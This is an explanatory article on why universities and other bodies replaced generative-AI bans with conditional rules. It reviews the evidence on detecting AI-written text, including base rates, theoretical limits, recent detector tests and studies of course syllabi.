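# What happens to AI bans that cannot be enforced

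## What does it mean to drop an AI ban because it cannot be enforced?

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, universities, publishers, legislatures and other bodies have banned certain uses of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). Some of these bodies later replaced the ban with a rule that allows the same use under conditions, often saying that they could not tell who was breaking the ban.

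The University of Sydney made such a change in 2025. Until then, students could use generative AI in an assignment only if the course coordinator had explicitly allowed it, according to the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*. In November 2024, the University of Sydney (2024) announced that it would reverse this default and then divide all assessments into two groups. "Secure" assessments take place in person under supervision, and examiners may exclude AI from them. All other assessments are "open", and *The Sydney Assessment Framework* does not let staff ban or restrict AI in them. Adam Bridgeman, the pro vice-chancellor responsible for educational innovation, called a blanket ban "not practical, enforceable or desirable".

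### Terms and forms of rule

A *prohibition* forbids a use, release or purchase of AI outright. An *accommodation* permits the same conduct under conditions, such as disclosure, labelling or limits on which tasks AI can be used for. A *retreat* replaces a prohibition with an accommodation for the same conduct. Sydney's old default was a prohibition with exceptions. Its rule for open assessments is an accommodation, because students may use AI but have to acknowledge how they used it. The change from the old rule to the new one is a retreat.

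*Enforcement technology* means the tools a rule-maker uses to find violations. For text, these are mainly detectors, programs that estimate from the content alone whether AI produced it. Other examples are watermarks, which are hidden signals that a generator puts in its output so software can recognise it later, and systems that track the chips companies use to train large models.

Several forms of rule lie between an outright ban and no rule.

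| Form of rule | What people may do | What an enforcer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Nothing involving AI | Whether someone used AI |
| Permission by task | Use AI for some purposes, such as editing, and not for others | What exactly the AI did |
| Disclosure | Use AI and report it | Whether someone who reported nothing used AI |
| Labelling | Publish AI content that carries a visible or machine-readable mark | Whether unmarked content came from AI |
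| No rule | Anything | Nothing |

The forms run from strict to permissive, but the more permissive ones are not proportionally easier to enforce, because every form except the last depends on how a person made something. For this reason the University of Sydney also told staff not to use scales or "traffic lights" that allow AI for certain purposes only. In its view, any unenforceable restriction damages an assessment's validity, meaning how well the mark measures what it is supposed to measure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, applies the same reasoning to disclosure. Reviewers who cannot verify a disclosure have to treat every submission as possibly AI-made, so honest work also takes more effort to review.

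Rules of the same type can also differ greatly in severity. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares two disclosure laws. California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while breaching the transparency provisions in the EU's AI Act can cost a developer 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. A disclosure duty can even be so expensive to meet that it works as a ban. Licensing is a mixed form, in which the law forbids an activity in general but authorises particular people or companies to carry it out.

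### Why enforcement fails

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers and computer scientists based mainly at Stanford University, examines four proposals for regulating AI in the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It argues that lawmakers should design a rule around compliance from the beginning, and it distinguishes two conditions for compliance.

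A rule is technically feasible if agreed engineering solutions exist for carrying it out. It can be infeasible because the technology doesn't exist, because experts disagree about what a goal such as fairness means in computational terms, or because the technology works only by sacrificing something else of value, as when protecting privacy makes discrimination harder to measure. A requirement that every AI system explain its predictions faces all three problems, since explanation methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, specialists disagree about which method is right, and explainable models may be less accurate.

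Institutional feasibility is the executive branch's capacity to develop and implement a rule. According to Guha and colleagues, proposed government audits of AI were not institutionally feasible because no American agency had the position or the resources to conduct them.

Their article is about proposed bans. Once a ban is in force, the practical problem is finding violators and acting against them. It helps to divide this problem by where enforcement fails.

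Some violations leave no reliable trace. A student who has a chatbot write a take-home essay hands in ordinary text. According to the University of Sydney, such a student can escape detection by having access to the newest model, knowing how to alter its output, or paying someone else to alter it. Watermarks might provide a trace, but specialists dispute whether they can work reliably for text. Hiring more staff to read essays does not solve this problem, because the essays contain no reliable evidence for them to find.

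In other cases, the evidence exists but checking for it costs too much. An examiner can tell whether a student uses AI if the student sits in a supervised room without a phone, smart glasses, a ring or an earpiece. In 2024, the University of Sydney received over 2.2 million assessment submissions, while students sat exams and in-semester tests roughly 290,000 times. The university concluded that it was sensible to place secure assessments at milestones in a degree, not in every course, because of the cost, inconvenience and intrusiveness of supervision. More money, or checks on a sample of the work, would help with this problem.

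A government can also know exactly which company released a model and still have no means of acting against it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no developer of the most advanced models, among them Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. All of them have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Better detection adds little here, because the government still needs jurisdiction over the company or the cooperation of the state where it is based.

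The missing trace is what Guha and colleagues would call a technical failure, while lack of reach is largely an institutional one. The burden of supervision can be either, because supervision strains budgets and also sacrifices privacy to gain certainty. A single ban can have several of these problems at once.

Two situations resemble a ban that cannot be enforced but differ from it. In the first, officials can detect violations but choose not to punish them. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report results to a federal database, where anyone can see that a report is missing. In a sample of trials that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% violated the reporting requirements, yet officials had avoided punitive action, although the law allows penalties of thousands of dollars a day. The second situation is avoidance. When the United States banned the export of powerful chips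 to China, the chip designer Nvidia produced slower ones that fell below the performance threshold. Selling them broke no rule, so any fault lay in where the government had set the threshold.

### A test for each case

Because a rule-maker can say "we cannot enforce this" for many reasons, the same questions have to be put to every supposed retreat:

- Was a ban in force?
- Did the rule-maker drop the ban, or only narrow it?
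- Did the rule-maker give enforcement as its reason, and does something else, such as usefulness, free speech, competition or lobbying, explain the change better?

Many apparent bans have no legal force. Schwab and colleagues found 127 provisions prohibiting some use, capability or outcome of AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. About half of the prohibitions on uses were legally binding, but only a fifth of those on capabilities were. Some of the most categorical wording appeared in non-binding security guidance or in bills that no legislature had passed. A government that abandons a draft ban is not retreating in the sense used here, because nobody was ever subject to the prohibition.

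Whether a ban was dropped or narrowed depends on what conduct it still forbids, not on the headline. Sydney gave up its ban for open assessments but can still ban AI in secure ones. A narrowed ban may be stricter in effect than the old one if examiners can enforce it where it still applies. Rule-makers can also limit how much assessment takes place where they cannot check for AI use. In September 2026, the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) announced that schools in New South Wales could set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's school-leaving qualification, worth at most 15% of the school-based assessment component. This restricts schools and gives students no new permission to use AI.

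The reason for a change is the hardest part to establish, because a university may give several, as Sydney did. Bridgeman's statement listed "enforceable" between "practical" and "desirable". In the same announcement Joanne Wright, the deputy vice-chancellor for education, justified the policy by the needs of the modern workforce, and the university was already giving students free access to Microsoft's Copilot. Liu and Bridgeman, in *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, later defended the policy mainly as a way to increase trust between teachers and students and give both more freedom to decide how to use the tools. By November 2026 the university was among those working with OpenAI to give students and staff access to its products, according to OpenAI's *Australian universities are creating AI-native graduates*.

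Sydney's new rule lets examiners ban AI in any subject, but only where someone can watch the student. If usefulness had been the university's only motive, one would expect it to allow AI in the subjects and tasks where graduates will need it and forbid it in others. That the rule depends on supervision suggests that failed detection was a major reason for ending the old one. Failed detection does not explain the choice of replacement, since the university could have responded by moving nearly all assessment into supervised rooms. It decided against this because of the cost of supervision and because it believed that students learn from open work in which they use AI.

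Political constraints can also lead lawmakers to replace a ban with a weaker rule. In a draft of their article, Guha and colleagues compare two possible laws on facial recognition by police. A ban needs broad agreement among lawmakers that the harms outweigh the benefits, whereas a duty to disclose its use needs agreement only that the public has an interest in knowing. A legislature without the votes for a ban may therefore settle for disclosure, even if it could have enforced the ban. Guha and colleagues leave political feasibility out of their analysis to concentrate on design and enforcement, but anyone asking why a body abandoned its ban has to consider it.

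### Giving up a detector and giving up a ban

Counts of dropped AI bans most often go wrong by including universities that only cancelled a detection contract. In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector but kept the company's plagiarism software. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), Vice Provost Bill Davis told instructors that his main concern was false accusation. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's output as evidence. Davis named six other research universities that had "banned" the detection software in misconduct cases.

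Inappropriate use of AI remained an offence at Washington State. Instructors still had to police it, and some were unhappy to have lost a tool for doing so. Two days after the memo, a post on the faculty senate's forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), relayed complaints that the change came mid-semester without warning and that the university was giving staff too little support against "substantial unauthorized AI use", particularly in online and writing-heavy courses. The University of Waterloo also stopped using Turnitin's AI detection, which it found unreliable, biased and too expensive, but its notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), still described detecting "prohibited use of AI" as important.

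A university's announcement about detection software may leave open what students are allowed to do with AI. du Toit (2026) reported that the University of the Free State in South Africa would stop using AI detection in all faculties from 1 July 2026, but this decision covers only staff use of detectors. A university can also cancel a detection contract for reasons other than failed detection. The University of Southampton's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* gave licence terms as the reason, because Turnitin intended to train AI services on students' work.

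Sometimes a university stops using a detector and retreats from its ban at the same time. Curtin University in Western Australia switched off Turnitin's detector on 1 January 2026. The *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) had announced the change as a matter of "trust and clarity" and of better assessment. Sydney had changed its rules, but Curtin only advised educators against bans. Its accompanying guide lets them prohibit AI in supervised assessments and calls prohibition elsewhere "inadvisable", because nobody can reliably detect AI use.

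A ban can also exist for years without any technology to enforce it. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. The proportion is higher for absolute bans than for conditional ones, with 27 of the 39 absolute bans naming no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of text that contain absolute bans. Criminal statutes and ethics charters rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation to expose violations, while conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. These figures cover what the legal texts specify, not how much detection takes place, so violations of a ban that names no mechanism may still be discovered when a victim or a colleague comes forward.

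## How well can AI-written text be detected?

When no victim or colleague reports a violation, a university that bans AI-written essays has to find evidence in the essays themselves. In 2023, most detectors meant to supply that evidence made too many mistakes to be useful in a disciplinary case. By 2026, the best ones rarely mistook human writing for AI text, but they still missed some AI text that imitated a particular author, and they could not tell permitted uses of AI from forbidden ones.

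### How detectors work

A detector scores a text and flags it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold. Unlike watermarks, most detectors work without help from the company that runs the language model. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) divides such detectors into classifiers that learn from examples and statistical tests that need no training of their own.

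To build the classifier described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI collected passages it believed people had written and split each into a prompt and a response. It then had a range of language models respond to the same prompts, and trained a language model to tell the human responses from the AI ones. Developers don't specify which features such a classifier should use, so it can also learn accidental differences. For example, ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than people's answers to the same prompts, and *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) warns that a classifier will tend to flag long human texts if its developers did not control for length.

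Statistical tests measure how predictable the wording is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word (strictly, every word or part of a word) that could come next and then picking one. The same model can also read an existing text and calculate how probable each of its words was. If the probabilities of the N words in a text are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the text's *perplexity* is

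perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)

If each word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Language models mostly pick likely words, while people make odder choices, so model text tends to have low perplexity. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested several detectors in 2026, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text. Another method, DetectGPT, makes many small changes to a text and checks how they affect its probability. Text from a model tends to lie near a peak of that model's probabilities, so most changes make it less likely.

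Both approaches have inherent weaknesses. Fortune (2025) points out that a trained classifier becomes less accurate as new text diverges from its training data, so its developers have to keep retraining it as companies release new models. Statistical tests often need either the word probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which its owner may keep secret, or assumptions about how that model writes. Some texts also contain no evidence of who wrote them. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

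### False positives, false negatives and base rates

The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, or at best leaves it unchanged.

The chance that a flagged essay came from AI depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all the essays that are AI-written. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI text.

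| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 4% | 1,800 | 320 | 15% |
| 200 (2%) | 4% | 180 | 392 | 69% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 0.1% | 1,800 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.1% | 180 | about 10 | 5% |

In the first row, the detector wrongly flags 4% of the 8,000 students who wrote their own essays, or 320, and correctly flags 1,800 others. In the second, it wrongly flags 4% of 9,800 honest students, or 392, and correctly flags only 180. The detector is the same in both rows, but far fewer students in the second used AI.

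If a ban leads many students to stop using AI, a larger share of the detector's remaining flags will be wrong. The number of innocent students flagged hardly depends on how many others use AI, and a university worried mainly about fairness should look at that number first.

A detector's false positive rate should also be judged over a whole degree. At a rate of 4%, a student who writes 30 essays without AI has about a 71% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is about 3%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once will probably do so again.

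### The first detectors

OpenAI released its classifier for AI-written text on 31 January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if less than about a quarter of the texts came from AI, most of the flagged ones would be human-written. OpenAI warned at the time against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision and said it was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

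Other tools from that period did better, though not well enough to support an accusation. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 of them in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, including the one Turnitin sells to universities. The researchers wrote or generated 54 documents themselves, nine in each of six groups, and made sure that none of the human-written ones had ever been online, where a language model might have learned from them. Every tool classified fewer than 80% of the documents correctly.

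Most of the errors were failures to detect AI text. On average, the tools missed about a fifth of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, about half of those that a person had lightly edited and 71% of those that paraphrasing software had rewritten. The false accusation rate was 2.4% for ordinary human texts, and all of these accusations came from one tool, GPTZero. The rate rose to 11.1% for texts that people had written in another language and then machine-translated.

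Turnitin flagged none of the 18 human-written documents, including the translated ones. But a detector that wrongly flags 15% of human writing would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. The study provides much stronger evidence that the tools missed edited AI text than it does about how often they wrongly flagged human writing.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence on false accusations. The study ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least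 one.

The 61% is an average over seven detectors and one small collection of essays, though people often quote it as the share of all non-native writers whose work detectors flag. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language, so Liang and colleagues tested the explanation they thought most likely, that people writing in a second language use a narrower vocabulary, which gives their text low perplexity. The false positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell from 61% to 12% when ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and the rate for the American essays rose from 5% to 57% when ChatGPT simplified them. The detectors were thus reacting largely to plain wording, and they flagged the TOEFL essays less often after AI had rewritten them.

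This experiment gives a strong reason not to treat low perplexity as evidence of cheating. It is weaker evidence about detectors that work differently, as Liang and colleagues warned. Most of the seven detectors tested used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for their calculations.

*Catching the wrong students*, a 2026 post by Aformeziem for a British higher education think tank, relies on both studies in calling for universities to stop using detectors as their main evidence of misconduct. The post also describes a case in which the student ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld a complaint against a university. Among other faults, the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. That criticism holds even if the detector turns out to be equally reliable for them.

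### Must detection fail as models improve?

Even better detectors may not work for long. *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2025), which first circulated in 2023, argues that as language models come to write more like people, the difference that detectors rely on disappears.

In the argument, human writing and AI writing are two probability distributions over all possible texts. For any set of texts, the chance that an AI text falls in the set may differ from the chance that a human text does. The largest such difference is the *total variation* distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

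A detector amounts to a choice of such a set, namely the texts that it flags. The share of AI texts it catches therefore cannot exceed the share of human texts it flags by more than the total variation:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation

If the total variation is 0.1 and a university tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, even a perfect detector can catch no more than 11% of AI texts. Sadasivan et al. state the limit in terms of the AUROC, a standard measure of detectors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a flawless one gets 1. If TV stands for the total variation, then

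AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation of 0.1, the AUROC cannot be higher than about 0.6.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the mathematics but think it too pessimistic for many practical cases, because it applies to a single sample of text. Someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account can look at hundreds of posts. If all the posts come from the same source, small differences add up, and the total variation between a human collection and an AI one approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Detection is therefore possible unless human and AI writing are exactly alike.

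But detectors need more text as models improve. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance between human and AI writing for a single sample, so halving δ requires about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

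The argument that more samples make detection possible applies better to social media accounts than to coursework. A teacher usually has one essay to judge, and adding the student's earlier essays helps only if the student used AI in all of them or none of them. It doesn't help in the most important case, a student who used AI once. Sentences within one essay also depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a separate result for dependent samples, in which detection requires more text.

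*Detecting AI-Generated Text* cites a theoretical estimate that about 500 words should be enough to detect AI writing even when it differs very little from human writing. The theory cannot establish how much the two differ at present, and only tests on real text can show whether detectors perform as well as the theory allows.

### What changed

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, considered the earlier independent tests out of date. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), they tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an older open-source one that its developers had trained on the output of GPT-2. Their human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020, taken from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four recent language models each wrote a matching passage of similar length for every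 human one.

The open-source detector flagged about 90% of the human passages even at a strict threshold, which made it useless. The commercial tools were much better than the detectors of 2023. With the threshold in the middle of each tool's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1% and 3% of the AI passages, depending on which model had written them, and GPTZero did about as well. Originality.ai missed 3% of the passages from one model and 37% of those from another.

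Much of Originality.ai's poor performance came from the threshold. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre, it missed no more than 5% in any category. But they chose these thresholds using the same passages they used to measure the errors, and the best values varied widely. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. A university that buys a detector will not know the best threshold for its own students' essays, so the results at fixed thresholds are a better guide to how the detector would perform there.

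All the detectors did worse on short texts. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% in one genre for passages of fewer than 50 words. Software that rewrites AI text to make it look human had little effect on Pangram, but it made GPTZero miss about half or more of the passages in most categories.

Jabarian and Imas also propose that institutions choose a detector using what they call a *policy cap*. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*, the institution first decides on the highest rate of false accusations it will accept. It then sets each detector's threshold to keep the false positive rate under that cap, and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. It can't compare their raw scores, because detectors calculate them differently and a score of 0.8 from one isn't equivalent to 0.8 from another.

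When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram stayed below the limit without missing many more AI texts. Jabarian and Imas report that it still missed only about 1% of the text from most models under a cap of 0.01%. Their sample is too small to support a cap that strict. A single error among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so the cap could only be met by making no errors on these particular texts.

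The cap usefully makes an institution decide how many false accusations it will tolerate before it is dealing with a particular student. But the share of accusations that are false still depends on how many essays are AI-written. If 2% of 10,000 essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, a cap of 0.5% allows 49 wrong flags alongside 180 correct ones, so about one accusation in five would be false. An institution therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common cheating is before it can choose a sensible cap.

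The price of detection software is unlikely to stop anyone from checking. Jabarian and Imas put the cost at 2.3 cents per AI passage caught with Pangram, but that counts only the fees for scanning AI passages. If one text in fifty is AI-written, a university has to scan fifty to find it, which raises the cost to a little over a dollar per AI text caught. Investigating the flagged texts fairly would cost far more.

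In June 2026 Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors against newer language models. It gathered 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. It then had three models write two sets of passages. For the first set, a model was given five passages by one of these writers and wrote a new piece in the same style. For the second, the same model wrote on the same topic from a prompt of only a few words.

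| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI text from a basic prompt missed | AI text imitating an author missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The detectors caught almost everything that the models wrote from a basic prompt. This matters for the impossibility argument because a detector can catch nearly all AI text while flagging almost no human text only if the distributions of AI and human text barely overlap. So at 500 words, the ordinary output of leading models in mid-2026 still had little statistical overlap with human writing.

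Imitation reduced the difference, most of all in science. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages (48%) in which Google's Gemini imitated an author, and GPTZero missed 36% of them. These percentages are rough because each such group had only 33 passages, but all three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because none of its passages were mixed. Counting those labels as detections would lower the overall miss rates for imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

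The absence of false positives is impressive, but no errors in 495 independent passages would still be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. In the example of 10,000 essays with 2% written by AI, that rate would make about a quarter of the flags wrong. The passages were also not fully independent, because each author contributed five. Results can also depend on the choice of human texts. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that an earlier test by the Authors Guild found Originality.ai reliable on human writing, yet the tool flagged 10% of the human fiction in Epoch AI's test.

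These tests also don't show whether the bias that Liang and colleagues found has gone. Epoch AI used work by accomplished published writers, and Jabarian and Imas compared genres, not first languages. The blog post *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) relays a check in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. That counts against a general bias towards flagging African writers, although Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of those articles. It is weaker evidence about students who are still learning English, and testing current detectors on essays like theirs would be more useful than citing the 2023 figure again.

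Specialists disagree about how well AI-written text can be detected. In August 2026, Nature ran a report headlined *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward*, which described scientists and publishers testing the new software. A few months earlier, the University of Florida (2026) had publicised a paper for a leading computer security conference in which Traynor and co-authors judged commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". The two sides may disagree partly because they expect different things of a detector. Security researchers ask whether it withstands people trying to defeat it, whereas a publisher flooded with careless submissions can benefit from a tool that catches only those.

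A university that stopped using detectors in 2023 because they accused innocent students had good reason, but one that cites the same studies to do so now needs newer evidence about the tool it uses. The argument that determined cheats can escape detection has held up better. A ban that relied on the detectors of 2026 would mostly catch students who submit a chatbot's answer unchanged, and would often miss those who work to disguise it.

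### When the rules allow some AI

Nearly all of these tests used texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, but many real texts are a mix. A student may write a draft and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or have a chatbot write the draft and then revise it by hand. According to the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, detectors return mixed percentages for a text that combines human and AI passages. A reader can't tell from such a percentage who had the ideas or who wrote the first draft.

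It may be unclear what counts as an error. Weber-Wulff and colleagues treated a flag on a machine-translated text as a false accusation because a person had written the original, although software had chosen every English word in the translation. The flag would be right under a rule against submitting machine-generated prose but wrong under one that allows translation software.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools which want to allow help with grammar should set a strict cap on false positives, so that the detector is unlikely to flag lightly edited work. With a strict cap, the detector will also miss more of the essays that AI wrote outright. The suggestion works only if edited human writing scores clearly lower than AI drafts, which cannot be established by testing only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Some newer methods try to measure how much AI has edited a text.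 These would help enforce rules about how much AI students may use, but not rules about what they may use it for.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that detectors address the wrong question. Their main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers in confidence before publication. Suppose a journal lets reviewers correct their language with AI but forbids them to delegate their judgement to it or share the manuscript. One reviewer reads the paper, writes a full assessment and has a chatbot polish the English. Another pastes the manuscript into a public chatbot, then writes the review unaided. Only the second reviewer has broken the rules, but a detector will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-written.

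A more accurate detector would not fix this, since it would only show with more certainty that AI had polished the first review. Whether somebody broke a rule depends on the text, how they produced it and what the rule says, but an ordinary detector analyzes only the text. The same text can comply with the rules in one place and break them in another. Of the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, only ICLR requires authors to report routine language editing by AI.

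Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore propose testing whether the author worked in a way that the policy permits or prohibits, instead of the usual test of whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The null hypothesis is that the author complied, so a false positive is a flag on anyone who did, including people who used AI as the rules allow.

This change makes the low false positive rates from recent tests less reassuring, because those rates describe only people who used no AI. Suppose a university allows AI for editing, and that of 10,000 students, 3,000 use it this way and 200 have it write the whole essay. A detector with a false positive rate of zero on purely human writing might still flag 10% of the edited essays, along with 90% of the fully AI-written ones. It would then flag 180 students correctly and 300 who had followed the rules.

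What would count as evidence of a violation is usually not in the text. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia distinguish four situations:

- the institution has only the finished text;
- it also has a structured statement from the author about how they used AI;
- it has records as well, such as an edit history or logs from an approved AI tool;
- it has observed most of the work as it happened.

An institution has to infer how the author worked if it has only the text, but can check if it has a nearly complete record of the work. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want detectors to report the probability that someone broke the particular rule, along with the conditions under which that figure is reliable, and to give no verdict when the evidence is insufficient. They also want anyone accused to be able to see the report and contest it.

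They concede that this is harder than ordinary detection. Policies are often vague, people conceal which tools they used, and different institutions would classify the same way of working differently. The most informative records are also the most intrusive, and they think a journal that logged its reviewers' keystrokes to find out who had delegated their judgement to AI would be replacing one governance failure with another. But they see ordinary detection as the right method for one kind of rule, a complete ban on AI-generated content. A university that replaces such a ban with permission for some uses therefore gives up the rule that text detectors suit best, and needs evidence from something other than the finished essay.

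## Did universities stop banning AI when detectors failed?

American universities mostly let individual teachers decide whether to ban AI, so university policies alone cannot show whether the bans ended. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024) examined the guidance that American institutions had published by early 2024. Sixty-five of them (56%) gave teachers sample statements about AI for their course syllabi. Sixty-four offered guidelines for a range of positions, such as "embrace", "limit" and "prohibit". Fifty-one (44%) discouraged teachers from using detectors. Advice against detectors became common while many universities were still helping teachers write bans.

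Harvard took this approach in summer 2023. Its Faculty of Arts and Sciences drafted three policies for teachers to choose from, one "maximally restrictive", one "fully-encouraging" and one in between. The drafts have since become common in the college's syllabi, according to The Harvard Crimson's *AI Shapes Classroom Embrace*. In the same semester, a student can therefore take one course that forbids AI and another that encourages it.

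### How course rules changed at one Texas university

The most detailed evidence on how teachers changed their rules comes from one large public university in Texas. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) used a large language model to classify 31,692 of the university's publicly available syllabi from 2021 to 2025. Many teachers introduced highly restrictive rules after ChatGPT was released, but the rules later eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026).

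Academic integrity was the main concern about AI in 63% of course materials in spring 2023 and 49% in autumn 2025. The share of syllabi with instructions to attribute AI use rose from 1% to 29% over roughly the same period, and the share that mentioned AI as a learning tool rose from almost nothing to 11%.

None of these figures measures the number of bans. A teacher who stops warning about cheating may still forbid AI, and one who asks for attribution may forbid some uses and want students to acknowledge the rest. Some of the change could also come from new teachers and new courses rather than from teachers changing their minds.

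Chirikov's breakdown by task gives a better idea of what teachers still forbade.

| Task | Share of policies mentioning the task that ban AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

These percentages may overstate how common the bans are, because a teacher who wants to forbid AI for a task has more reason to mention it. But many teachers who wrote rules for particular tasks still banned AI from the central parts of an essay.

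Chirikov told Times Higher Education that outright bans tend not to last, "possibly because they are hard to enforce". This is a guess, since teachers rarely explain their motives in syllabi. Chirikov also doubted that teachers had simply given up on policing AI, because they were adding assignments that require students to use it. Some courses treated AI as a tool to use throughout, even in exams.

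The differences between tasks also suggest that enforcement was not the main consideration. The policies banned AI for reasoning about three times as often as for coding, although teachers have no obviously better way to detect its use at home for solving problems than for writing code. If teachers had kept only the bans they could enforce, both kinds of ban should be rare. It seems more likely that they kept bans on tasks students were supposed to learn to do themselves.

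*Editrail* (2026), a paper on software that shows how students used AI while programming, includes interviews with computing instructors. In introductory courses, 8 instructors banned AI entirely and 12 others allowed it with restrictions. None of the advanced courses had a ban. Most of the instructors said they wanted students to learn to solve problems independently before turning to AI. They also found their rules hard to enforce, and one said, "I cannot force students not to use AI." But enforcement is difficult in advanced courses too, so it does not explain why only introductory courses had bans.

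### What university policies still prohibit

By 2026, few universities that published a general position on AI prohibited it by default. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) classified 55 policy documents, mostly from universities but also from regulators, professional bodies and publishers. Of these, 4 prohibited AI by default, 24 permitted it with limits, 14 left the decision to staff and 4 expected people to use it. The remaining 9 relied on disclosure or had no clear default.

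Most of the documents (32) took no position on detectors. Of the 23 that did, 16 rejected them, 5 accepted a detector's result only as an indicator, one favoured preventing AI use by technical means, and one required detection.

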